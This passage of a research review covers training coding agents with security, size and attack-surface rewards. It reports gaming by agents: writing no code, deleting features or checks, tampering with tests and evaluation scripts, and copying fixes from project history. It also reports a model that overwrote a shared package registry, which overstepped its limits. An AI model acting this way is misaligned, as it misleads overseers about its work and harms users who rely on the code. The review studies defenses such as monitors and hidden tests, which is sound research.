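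Their detector is a language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 37,000 labelled code samples, each with a step-by-step analysis by GPT-4.1, then used GRPO to reward correct verdicts on further samples. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, the model they started from | 61.9% | 55.7% |
| The same model after training | 59.4% | 81.2% |
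| R2Vul 7B, an earlier detector | 56.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.2% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.6% | 88.4% |

Training raised the detector's recall a lot and lowered its precision slightly. But a precision of 59% is poor on these benchmarks, which seem to contain about as much secure code as vulnerable code. If the split is even, the detector flagged more than half of the secure samples. On PrimeVul, a benchmark of C and C++ functions, its precision was 50.3% and its recall 80.7%. Again assuming an even split, it flagged about 80% of the secure functions, nearly the same share as of the vulnerable ones. Its precision was highest (72.7%) on R2Vul, a dataset it had also trained on.

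Wu and colleagues told the detector which type of weakness to look for. Without this hint, its average F1 fell from 67.9 to 64.0. They could give the hint because they had designed each training task to invite a particular weakness, but nobody would know which one to name for an ordinary bug report.

### Tasks that invite mistakes

A model can't learn from a security reward if the checker never finds a problem in its code. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gave 40% of the reward for code in which the Python analyser Bandit found no problems. The pilot tested four versions of a small model on 20 programming puzzles each, and Bandit found no problems in any of the programs. The pilot therefore can't show whether the security reward had any effect.

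Wu and colleagues built their tasks from known vulnerabilities. They gave a language model a real vulnerable function and asked it to list five or ten kinds of software that might contain similar code. For each kind, the model wrote a programming task likely to lead a developer into the same mistake, without mentioning the mistake. For example, one function that set a default directory had a weakness involving file-system links that point somewhere else. A task based on it asked for a build tool that saves files in a folder named by the user. Code that checks the folder's name but ignores links could write outside the permitted area. The method produced about 24,000 tasks in five programming languages, covering 24 types of weakness.

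### A reward that tolerates longer code

The training system, SecCoderX, has no unit tests. It instead compares each attempt with the code that the same model wrote for the task before training, on the assumption that code of similar length and structure probably still does the job. The reward is:

*R* = *f* + *v* + *l* + *v* × *l* × (1 + *a*)

- *f* is 1 if the answer is formatted correctly and 0 otherwise.
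- *v* is 2 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 if it finds one.
- *l* is 1 if the code is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original. It is −0.5 if the code is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits.
- *a* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original's syntactic structure the new code keeps.

The table shows the reward for correctly formatted code that keeps half of the structure (*a* = 0.5).

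| Length compared with the original | Detector finds a flaw | Detector finds none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same length | 2 | 7 |
| 40% shorter | 0.5 | 1 |
| 60% longer | −1 | −5 |

An empty program contains no vulnerabilities but scores −3, so the model can't gain by writing nothing. The formula also gives secure code a lower reward than vulnerable code when the code is 60% longer, because the length score is then negative and multiplies the security score.

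SecCoderX lets a program grow by half without penalty but penalises it for losing more than 30% of its lines, because most security fixes add something, such as a check or an error handler. The structural score also falls mainly when parts of the original disappear. A pure preference for less code would work in the opposite direction. If the original program had 100 lines, all 40 lines that Patch B adds, including the debug route, would fall within SecCoderX's growth limit. A model that deleted 31 unneeded lines from the same program would lose most of its reward.

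### SecCoderX's results

Wu and colleagues trained three models and tested them on two sets of security-related tasks. In the combined score, a program gets credit for working only if it is also secure.

| Model | Training | Secure | Function | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 7B | None | 44.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | SecCoderX | 49.0% | 41.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | None | 47.6% | 52.4% | 28.4% |
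| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | SecCoderX | 55.4% | 51.0% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

The paper describes the combined gain as about 10%, but that is relative, and the gain in percentage points was between 2 and 3.5. Two earlier methods did worse than no training. One made the 7B Qwen model's code slightly more secure and the other made it slightly less secure, but both broke so much of the code that the combined score fell to about 20%.

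SecCoderX's gains were smaller on the more demanding of the two test sets. On CWEval, which uses unit tests to check whether code works, the 7B Qwen model's combined score rose from 32.9% to 34.3%, and CodeLlama's fell slightly. On CyberSecEval, where another language model judged whether the code worked, the Qwen model's score rose from 32.0% to 37.3%.

One example raises doubts about what the security scores measure. The untrained model's code measured the text, reserved enough memory for it, and copied it with C functions that don't check for available space. The trained model replaced those functions with a copy of fixed length. This is better practice, but the original could overflow only if something lengthened the text between the measurement and the copy, which is a much less serious danger than most buffer overflows.

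Using a larger model also raised the combined score more than this training did. An untrained 14B Qwen model scored 41.8%, because its code was about as secure as the trained 7B model's and worked more often.

Wu and colleagues then removed parts of the reward, one at a time, for the 7B Qwen model.

| Reward | Secure | Function | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reward | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |
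| Without the vulnerability score | 48.1% | 59.7% | 33.2% |
| Without the length score | 48.3% | 57.1% | 33.5% |
| Without the structural score | 56.0% | 50.8% | 36.4% |

Without the vulnerability score, training hardly made the model's code more secure. Removing the length score did almost as much harm. Wu and colleagues suggest that a limit on length keeps the model close to its original answer, where it can find small fixes. But the length score also multiplies the security score, so removing it may have changed how much security counted toward the reward. With the structural score, the code worked more often but was slightly less secure, perhaps because some fixes require a different structure.

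### Combining program analysis with unit tests

A reward can directly measure whether code works if the tasks come with unit tests. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, found CodeQL ineffective on their tasks and built their own analyser. It traces whether user input can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without passing through a safeguard. They designed it to catch as many flaws as possible, accepting more false alarms. It could be fairly simple because the programs were short.

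If *q* is 1 when the analyser finds no flaw and 0 otherwise, and *u* is the share of unit tests passed, their system, REAL, uses this reward:

*R* = α*q* + (1 − α)*u*

Code that doesn't run gets a reward of −1. The table shows how each part of the reward affected a 7B model. SecCodePLT+ covers many types of weakness, while SafeSQL covers only database queries.

| Reward | SecCodePLT+: works | Secure | Both | SafeSQL: works | Secure | Both |
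| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Unit tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Analyser only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Unit tests and analyser | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

On SafeSQL, rewarding unit tests alone cut the share of secure programs from 88.2% to 5.9%, presumably because pasting a user's input straight into a query is an easy way to pass the tests. Security also fell on both datasets for the two smaller models. This is the clearest evidence that a test-only reward can make programs less secure.

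When the reward combined unit tests and the analyser, the model's code worked nearly as often as with unit tests alone and was about as secure as with the analyser alone. The experiment's main weakness is that the same analyser, which covers 18 types of weakness, set the reward and measured the result, so flaws it can't recognise would not appear in the table. Yao and colleagues also tried security unit tests in place of the analyser, and the model did worse on every measure. Using the analyser to measure security favours it in that comparison, but doesn't affect the comparison of how often the code worked (63.4% with security unit tests against 75.6% with the analyser on SecCodePLT+).

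In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the security analyser with checks for maintainability problems, including missing type annotations, type errors and unreachable code. The share of programs that passed both these checks and the unit tests rose from 10.8% to 62.0%. This reward comes close to penalising unneeded code, but removing unreachable code doesn't make a program less exposed. The same is true of much of the code that Chisel could delete.

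### Rewarding individual tokens

SecCoderX and REAL evaluate each program as a whole, even though a vulnerability may depend on one line. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger teacher model marks the tokens that make a program safe, and each marked token earns a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it sets a penalty based on its severity and spreads it evenly over all the program's tokens. The bonuses and penalties are added to an ordinary score from a reward model.

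Before this stage, Quan and colleagues trained the model on examples of finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The table shows how often a 7B Qwen model's C or C++ programs on CWEval were both correct and secure.

| Training | Correct and secure |
| --- | --- |
| None | 28.9% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 26.9% |
| Examples | 32.7% |
| Examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 30.8% |
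| Reinforcement learning with token rewards | 34.6% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning with token rewards | 38.5% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score whether or not the model had seen the examples, while the version with token rewards raised it. With the full method, SRCode, the model's score rose from 65.9% to 69.5% on one general coding benchmark and stayed the same on another.

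The comparison doesn't show that the improvement came from judging individual tokens. Removing the token rewards also seems to remove the teacher's verdict on security, leaving only a general measure of quality. A fairer test would keep the teacher's verdict but give it as a single score for the whole program.

For the export route, this method could reward the ownership check without giving the same bonus to the debug route beside it. But every protective token earns the same bonus, so a long check can earn more than a short one that works equally well. This might encourage redundant checks.

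### Agents that work on whole projects

A security test can carry out an attack and see whether it succeeds, as the bug-exposing test for the export route does. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, used tests of this kind to train an agent based on a 35B Qwen model. The reward has five levels:

- 1 if the patch passes both the functional and the security tests
- 0.5 if it passes only the functional tests
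- −0.5 if it fails both
- −0.75 if it can't be applied to the project
- −1 if there is no patch

The researchers first trained the agent to imitate successful runs by stronger models, along with examples of planning for security risks and writing security tests. They added these examples because insecure runs had contained much less planning and testing. They then trained the agent with GRPO, using only groups of runs in which the rewards differed and at least one was positive. The table shows results on two held-out sets of tasks. In AutoBaxBench, agents build web services from scratch, and in PatchEval-Gen, they add features to existing projects.

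| Stage | AutoBaxBench: works | Works and secure | PatchEval-Gen: works | Works and secure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 33.7% | 18.5% | 58.3% | 13.3% |
| After imitation | 47.7% | 32.2% | 62.0% | 12.7% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 51.0% | 33.9% | 60.7% | 14.0% |

Imitation produced most of the gain on AutoBaxBench. On PatchEval-Gen, where the tasks are closer to writing a patch, the whole training process raised the share of secure solutions by less than one percentage point.

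GRPO did better than imitation on types of weakness missing from the training data. On 140 tasks involving such weaknesses, from a similar benchmark of web services, the share of solutions that worked and were secure rose from 10.7% to 13.6% after imitation and 17.9% after GRPO. On 78 tasks in existing projects, that share rose from 7.7% to 12.8% and then 15.4%. Security training didn't hurt ordinary bug fixing. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 60.9% of tasks before training, 65.0% after imitation and 63.4% after GRPO.

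One obstacle is that agents rarely earn the full reward. About 15% of training attempts did so on PatchEval-Gen, compared with 30% on AutoBaxBench. Wang and colleagues therefore tried another method, in which a copy of the model is given a hint about the vulnerability and the agent learns to imitate that copy's choices without the hint. This raised the secure share on PatchEval-Gen to 15.3%, but on AutoBaxBench the agent's code worked less often than it did with GRPO (46.8%).

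Training on attacks also requires tests that any good defence can pass. Developers' security tests often pass only with the exact fix the developers chose. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had an agent write tests that check for the effect of an attack. A test for the export route would pass whether the service refused the request or redirected the user, as long as the stranger's file stayed private. The researchers kept a set of tests only if at least one test failed on the vulnerable version of the project and passed on the fixed version.

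The researchers compared these tests with developers' tests on 2,450 working solutions. The new tests rejected 98.6% of the vulnerable solutions and 2.8% of the secure ones, while the developers' tests rejected 98.3% and 16.7%. The true error rates may be slightly higher, because the researchers assumed that both sets of tests were right whenever they agreed. Even so, the new tests seem much more reliable than SecCoderX's detector. Such tests were also clearly needed, since 74% of the working solutions were vulnerable even though every agent had received a security reminder or hint.

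The resulting collection, AuraGym, has 679 tasks from 344 projects and covers 177 types of weakness. So far, its developers have used it only to select successful runs for a 4B model to imitate, and they leave reinforcement learning with these tests to future work. On a set of Python tasks, the share of the model's solutions that worked rose from 12.9% to 28.0%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from 2.1% to 5.9%. Much of the security gain came from the model writing more code that worked.

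### An environment that also scores patch size

DeepSource, a company that sells static analysis, has built a prototype training environment around a real vulnerability in a Go library. The flaw lets an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder. The reward is a weighted sum:

| What the reward measures | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| A custom analyser rule no longer finds the flaw | 0.40 |
| The patch adds no new problems that the analyser can find | 0.25 |
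| Regression tests pass, including an attack | 0.20 |
| Overall number of problems in the project | 0.10 |
| Small patch | 0.05 |

DeepSource ran ten models through the environment, for 29 attempts in total. Every attempt passed the analyser, but the tests showed that two had left the flaw in place. Those two still scored about 0.80 out of 1.

The other 27 attempts differed only in their patch-size scores, which ranged from 0 to 0.97. DeepSource regards patch size as a useful signal and gives it a small weight. But standard GRPO would cancel that weight in any group where all the attempts passed everything else, as most groups would here. The agent would then be learning almost entirely to write smaller patches. The company has not yet trained a model in this environment, so nobody knows whether that would make the fixes better or worse.

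### Has anyone rewarded a smaller attack surface?

No published experiment appears to have rewarded a coding agent for adding fewer entry points, libraries or permissions. Existing rewards combine many other measures. For example, the reward in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* covers syntax, correctness, style, security and whether code runs in a simulator.

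Translating C programs into Rust is a likely use for a related reward. Rust's compiler prevents many memory errors, except in blocks that a programmer marks as unsafe. A script can count those blocks, and having fewer of them leaves less code where such errors can occur. There seems to be no published experiment with this reward either, though a larger translation system could easily include one.

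The security checks in this section could miss a new entry point. Patch B would pass a test that attacks the export route, even though it adds a debug route. SecCoderX's detector might also miss the debug route if its hint named a different type of weakness, and an analyser would need a rule to catch it. A count of entry points would include the debug route even if nobody had found a flaw in it, but it wouldn't reward the ownership check.

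Developers could use the existing AuraGym environment to reward agents both for passing security tests and for keeping the attack surface small. Its tasks come from features that developers had already written and repaired, so a script could penalise only the routes and libraries in an agent's version that aren't in the repaired one. The security tests would still check whether the feature was safe.

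## How could an agent game these rewards?

An agent could game any of these rewards, because every metric can improve while the software stays the same or gets worse. Researchers have seen models do this in training by writing no code, and coding agents often pass weak tests with fixes they copied or faked. Most of the tricks specific to complexity and exposure are still inferences, because almost nobody has trained agents on those metrics.

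### Tricks for each metric

In the table, "observed" means researchers saw the behaviour in models trained with a related reward, and "inferred" means the behaviour follows from how the metric works.

| Metric | How the score can improve while the program does not | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch size | Changing nothing | Observed |
| Patch size | Packing several statements into one line | Inferred |
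| Complexity | Splitting functions | Inferred |
| Complexity | Dropping error handling | Inferred for agents, though debloating tools did it |
| Exposure | Deleting features | Inferred for agents, though debloating tools did it |
| Exposure | Merging several routes into one that does everything | Inferred |
| Lines of code | Moving code into a library or configuration file | Inferred |
| Analyser findings | Writing no code, or only comments | Observed |
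| Analyser findings | Writing flawed code that no rule covers | Inferred |

The best-documented way to game these rewards is to do nothing. Crocodil's model returned a fifth of its functions unchanged, and security rewards have had a similar effect. *PurpCode* (2025), which describes a model trained to write safer code, reports that under a pass-or-fail reward, models learn that "generating no code is always 'secure'". The model's developers then gave the full reward only to responses that contained secure code. Vulnerable code received nothing, but a refusal without code received 0.8 because the model also had to learn to refuse malicious requests. On tasks with this reward, refusing would still have a higher expected reward if the model had less than an 80% chance of writing secure code. Training on ordinary coding tasks at the same time may have offset this incentive.

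*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, describes the same problem in REAL, the system that combined unit tests with program analysis. When the reward covered only quality, the model produced empty code or comments. The review also cites Skopin and Kotelnikov, who found that penalties from a static analyser alone made small models write shorter answers. SecCoderX avoids the empty-code problem by penalising programs much shorter than the original.

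An agent can reduce the number of changed lines by writing several statements on one line, which makes the code harder to read. Developers can remove most of this incentive by counting tokens instead of lines.

Splitting a function lowers its cyclomatic complexity without removing any branches. If developers add up the complexity of all functions, each new function adds a point, so the agent gains by merging functions that should stay separate. Counting only branches avoids both problems, but the agent can still delete branches the program needs. Error handling is an easy target because ordinary tests rarely trigger errors, which is also why debloating tools removed it. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists skipped error handling and pruned branches among 54 kinds of reward hacking. However, a model wrote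 the paper's examples on request, so they don't show that training produces these behaviours.

Patch C shows how deleting a feature can reduce exposure. A subtler method is to merge routes. An agent could replace separate routes for exporting, previewing and deleting files with one route that takes the action's name as a parameter. This reduces the number of entry points from three to one, but an attacker can still do everything they could before.

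The Manadhata-Wing metric doesn't reliably prevent this. With the values from the FTP study, a function that runs as root behind a login scores 5/3 = 1.67, and a function that runs under ProFTPD's special account and is open to anyone scores 4/1 = 4. Together they score 5.67. If an agent merged them into one function that runs as root and is open to anyone, the score would fall to 5/1 = 5, even though strangers could reach code that runs with full administrator rights.

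An agent can hide both size and exposure by moving code. If a script counts only lines of source code, the agent can lower the count by moving logic into a configuration file that the program reads at startup. Moving code into a new library also lowers the count, but a penalty on libraries would catch that.

An analyser gives the same score to a repaired flaw and to one rewritten in a form its rules don't recognise. An agent can learn to write such flaws without knowing the rules, because training reinforces secure attempts and any whose flaws the analyser misses. Even without training, two attempts in DeepSource's environment passed the analyser's checks but left the vulnerability in place.

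Rewards based on a model's judgment can instead encourage longer code. *The Verification Horizon* reports that when the Qwen team rewarded web page code using judges that looked only at screenshots and source code, models learned to raise their scores by writing increasingly verbose code. A judge that operated the page in a browser did not have this effect. If developers combine a size penalty with a model's opinion of code quality, the two may therefore partly cancel.

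### What theory says about safe proxies

Any reward based on a count of entry points can probably be gamed. Skalse and colleagues proved that, apart from constant rewards, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every possible way of behaving exactly as the true reward does. Considering only behaviour that scores close to the maximum doesn't change this. Other unhackable proxies exist for a finite list of behaviours, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identifies. But a language model isn't limited to such a list, because it chooses its words at random, with probabilities that training can adjust continuously.

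Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't gain reward by doing less valuable work. If it covers only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much. Roughly, a reward can safely omit things if their combined value is no more than that of any one thing it includes. A reward that counts entry points but doesn't check whether owners can still export their files fails this test, because the export feature is worth more than having one fewer entry point.

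A hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments with deliberately flawed rewards in which hacking occurred in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their standard for an unhackable reward "clearly too restrictive". Developers have to test a particular reward to find out how prone it is to gaming.

### How often tests accept wrong patches

All the rewards for small or less exposed patches rely on tests to check that a patch works. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such tests accept a patch that doesn't work. The main audit covered 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two Python projects. For each task, Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests that exposed the bug and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix. The model then proposed up to three patches meant to pass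 the tests without solving the problem.

If a patch passed, Rajan compared its text with the developers' fix. Another model then wrote a script that ran both versions on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable only if a passing patch behaved differently from the fix.

| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input described in the bug report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
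| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix on other inputs and still be a valid solution. The results depend heavily on the attacker, so a test suite that seems strong against one model may be weak against another. In one successful attack, the patch checked whether a test was calling the function and skipped the fix only in that case. Another attack's patch applied a database's security settings only for the exact file names in the test.

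An earlier version of the audit reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had found 14 hackable tasks, or 28.6%. Rajan checked these and found that three passed only with the developers' own fix, which the attacker had submitted as an exploit. Removing them lowered the rate to 22.4%. This mistake was more common when the attacker couldn't see the fix. Of the 91 passing "exploits" that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote under those conditions, 28 were the real fix. Rajan suggests that when a bug is small, the shortest passing patch is often the correct one, which is mildly encouraging for size penalties. The model may also have memorised some of these fixes.

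These attackers were trying to cheat, whereas an agent in training usually starts out trying to solve the task. Rajan therefore also examined patches that developers had used as training data because they passed the tests. Of 873 patches used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, 19.4% behaved differently from the known fix on an input described in the bug report. A model reviewer classified most of these differences as harmless or unclear, but classified 6.9% of all the patches as wrong. In other model reviews, the share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked the verdicts. In a second training set, the share was 5.4%.

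Some of the wrong patches weakened security. One removed two checks from a login service, including the requirement for an encrypted connection. Another sent a cookie to every subdomain of a site even though the setting was supposed to prevent that. A penalty on size or complexity would have favored patches like the first, because deleting a check makes a program shorter and removes branches.

Wrong patches are rarer among the best current agents. Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches among 1,344 passing ones (0.9%) by five leading models on DeepSWE. This is a minimum because the criteria were strict. It is also unclear how much weak tests harm training. Rajan cites an experiment with GRPO on short Python problems in which leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.20 percentage points.

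### Shortcuts that remain after hardening

Agents can also pass good tests without doing the work. Before training, the Qwen team removed later changes from each project's history, since these could reveal the fix, and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it. *The Verification Horizon* reports how often the agent still behaved suspiciously. Of all its attempts, 59.99% passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
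| --- | --- | --- |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Tampering with tests | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

Attempts that used shortcuts in the environment itself passed less often than average, and the team concludes that hardening reduced the advantage of these shortcuts. Another possible explanation for the lower pass rate is that the agent turns to them when it is already struggling. Retrieving an existing solution was uncommon but worked well, and cleaning the environment could not fully prevent it.

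Without further safeguards, the share of attempts that passed without a recognised shortcut could fall sharply late in training, even while the overall pass rate stayed high. The team prevented this with a monitor that penalised shortcuts. Because an agent may discover new shortcuts during training, the team kept updating the monitor by having a model review recent attempts for them.

Other developers have found similar behaviour. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a training method for agents, reports that models took fixes from a project's history and copied missing functions from leftover build files or a parallel folder. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that downloaded the published fix from the original project.

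A size or exposure penalty would do little to discourage an agent from copying the developers' fix. A reward that compares the agent's patch with that fix would even give the copy a perfect score for size. The agent would get the full reward without learning to write a small, safe patch itself.

### Testing existing features

Hidden tests for existing features are the most direct defence against an agent deleting features. If the agent can't see which features the tests cover, removing any feature risks failing a test. The tests still have to cover the features well.

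The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the AI company Reflection, describes one way to find gaps in a task's hidden tests. A reviewing agent first lists the requirements it can identify from the task and the original code, without looking at the tests. It then checks whether breaking each requirement would make a test fail, and tries to write incomplete solutions that pass. For an exposure reward, the list could include every feature that users can reach through an existing route.

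Language models can write the missing tests, but developers need to run those tests before relying on them. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the new tests that gave a clear result failed on the developers' correct fix. A model judge rated seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. A later version of the system kept a test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it. It produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data.

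Developers could do the same for deletion by disabling each route in turn and checking that at least one test fails. Rajan used a related method on scientific tasks, corrupting correct outputs to check whether the graders would reject them. Five of the 40 graders accepted outputs they should have rejected, and none of the attacking models had found those weaknesses.

### Crediting only avoided increases

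Giving no credit for removals is a simple defence against Patch C, but it doesn't stop an agent from hiding new functions behind existing routes. For example, an agent asked to let users share and rename files could add both functions as new actions on the export route, without changing the number of entry points.

A script could catch this by counting the operations that each route offers and recording who may use each one. That is harder to automate than counting routes, because an operation can depend on any value in a request. Comparing the result with the developers' version, if one exists, would help reveal an agent that put three operations behind one route when the developers used three routes.

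### Keeping some metrics out of training

Using several metrics stops some tricks from increasing the reward. For example, moving code into a new library improves the line count but worsens the library count. But each extra metric can cause its own problems. In one case, adding a cognitive complexity metric to a reward made repairs both larger and more complex.

Developers can keep some metrics out of the reward and use them only to check the trained agent. If the number of entry points falls during training but the number of successful test attacks doesn't, the agent has probably learned to lower the count without making the code harder to attack. Evidence that this works for code quality is scarce. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no well-documented study that used a learned model of readability or maintainability as a reward and then measured the results with independent tools.

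The withheld metric has to measure something different from what the reward measures. Lines of code, comment density and complexity all change with length, so an agent that writes less could improve on all three. Attacks on the running program and tests of its features would be more informative. Developers also have to avoid repeatedly adjusting the reward until the withheld metric looks good, because that would select agents that happen to satisfy it.

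### Protecting the tests and settings

An agent shouldn't be able to change how its work is scored. Reflection's report describes grading each patch in a separate environment, so that the agent's other changes to its own environment don't carry over. For some tasks, the grading program also rejects unauthorised changes to the settings that select which tests run. *Maco-RL* isolates the protected test files and restores the originals.

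The same protection should cover the settings of any analyser and the script that counts routes, libraries or permissions. Otherwise, an agent could lower the number of findings by changing what the analyser checks. This reliably defends against tampering, but it doesn't stop an agent from writing bad code under the correct settings.

### Reviewing successful attempts

Reflection also had a model review every patch that passed the tests, along with the tests themselves. A patch received no reward if the reviewer found that it had exploited the tests. This seems well suited to catching gaming by deletion or merging, because the evidence is in the patch. A copied fix is harder to recognise, since the patch looks correct and only the agent's earlier actions show where it came from. The Qwen team's monitor reads those actions too.

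The *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't report how often its reviewer was right. Deshpande and colleagues tested models on 517 records of coding sessions, about half of which contained reward hacking. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score for detection of 45% when given one session at a time and 63% when given several to compare. GRPO already produces several attempts at each task, so a reviewer could compare them during training. The sessions were artificial and newer models are more capable, so a current reviewer may do better.

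The kinds of mistakes the models made matter more here than their exact score. They were good at noticing altered tests but often dismissed badly structured solutions as ordinary poor engineering. They could dismiss split functions or code packed into fewer lines for the same reason. A reviewer would probably do better with specific questions, such as whether the patch removed a check or let an existing route do something new.

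Reflection also used an attacking agent, mainly on tasks in a command-line terminal. The agent tried to earn the full reward with an incorrect or incomplete solution, and the team discarded every task on which it succeeded. Developers could test an exposure reward the same way before training, by asking an agent to lower the score without making the program safer. Testing a small sample would cost little, since Rajan's checks on the SWE-bench tasks cost $14.36 in model calls.

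Even with these precautions, the finished Beam model sometimes took insecure shortcuts. The security company Gray Swan gave it tasks that it could complete either honestly or by breaking a stated rule. In 6 of 44 attempts, Beam passed the tests by adopting an insecure fix from an internal forum. In 3 of 5 attempts at another task, it overwrote a package registry that other people relied on, which was the only way to complete the task. Reflection gives no results for a version trained without the defences, so we can't tell from these figures how much the defences helped.

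## Does preferring smaller changes cost task success or security?

On small, local repairs, training a model to make smaller edits has lowered pass rates little or not at all. There is no comparable evidence for new features, migrations or redesigns, and on large refactorings agents already tend to change too little. A preference for small changes could lead an agent to leave out protective code or skip the reorganising that keeps a program easy to extend.

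### Leaving broken code alone

The smallest possible patch is an empty one, which is sometimes correct. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognize when the code needs no change. Their benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks that already include the developers' fix, so the agent should leave the code alone, though it may add tests or documentation. They also tested agents on 150 partly solved tasks, which start from a weak model's faulty patch and still need work, and on ordinary new tasks.

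When five recent models received only the bug report, they made unnecessary code changes in 35% to 65% of the solved tasks. The table shows how often two of the models left the code unchanged under different instructions.

| State of the code | Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved (leaving it alone is right) | Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Solved | Edit the code to fix this | 56.5% | 36.5% |
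| Solved | Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Solved | Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes | 80.5% | 88.5% |
| Partly solved (leaving it alone is wrong) | Bug report only | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| Partly solved | Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes | 81.3% | 93.6% |

Telling the agents that they could make no changes helped a lot on solved tasks and did no measurable harm on new ones, where Sonnet resolved 72.5% with the instruction and 72.0% without it. But on partly solved tasks, which included a faulty patch, both models wrongly left the code alone even more often. Sonnet's resolve rate fell from 8.7% to 6.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5.3% to 2.9%. Without the faulty patch, Sonnet resolved 27.3% of the same tasks and GPT-5.4 mini resolved 24.4%. The instruction seems to have made the agents less inclined to edit but no better at judging whether an edit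 was needed.

Agents sometimes edit code even after recognising that a bug is already fixed. When told to reproduce the bug first, Sonnet identified it as already fixed in 79.5% of runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%. When explicitly allowed to make no changes, Sonnet identified the bug as fixed about as often (81.0%) and left the code alone in 80.5% of runs. It had checked the project's history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly changed nothing, compared with 31.4% of those where it made unnecessary edits.

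Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents over-edit because nearly all their training tasks require a change. Developers could add tasks that are already solved to the training set. A reward based only on tests would give full marks to both an empty patch and a harmless but pointless edit, while a size penalty would favour the empty patch. Developers would also need to add partly solved tasks, so that agents lose reward for stopping too early. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only instructions, so it is unclear whether such training would teach agents to tell solved tasks from partly solved ones.

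### When a passing patch scores below a failure

A size penalty can also make a correct patch worth less than a broken one. With the reward that Zhu and colleagues used (0.1 − *E* for a pass and −0.2 for a failure), this happens when the excess edit distance *E* is above 0.3. If developers multiply the excess by a weight λ, a passing repair earns the same as a failure when:

0.1 − λ*E* = −0.2, so *E* = 0.3/λ

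The original reward uses a weight of 1. Doubling that weight halves the limit on the excess to 0.15. If the weight is below 0.3, a passing repair always earns the higher reward, because the excess can't be more than 1.

The penalty can reduce task success well before that point. Suppose an agent can write a broad fix with an excess of 0.1 that passes 60% of the time, or a minimal fix with no excess that passes less often. The last column shows how often the minimal fix must pass to earn the same average reward as the broad one.

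| Weight λ | Excess at which a pass equals a failure | Pass rate the minimal fix needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | None | 58% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 20% |

At a weight of 1, the agent could lose a third of its successes without losing any reward.

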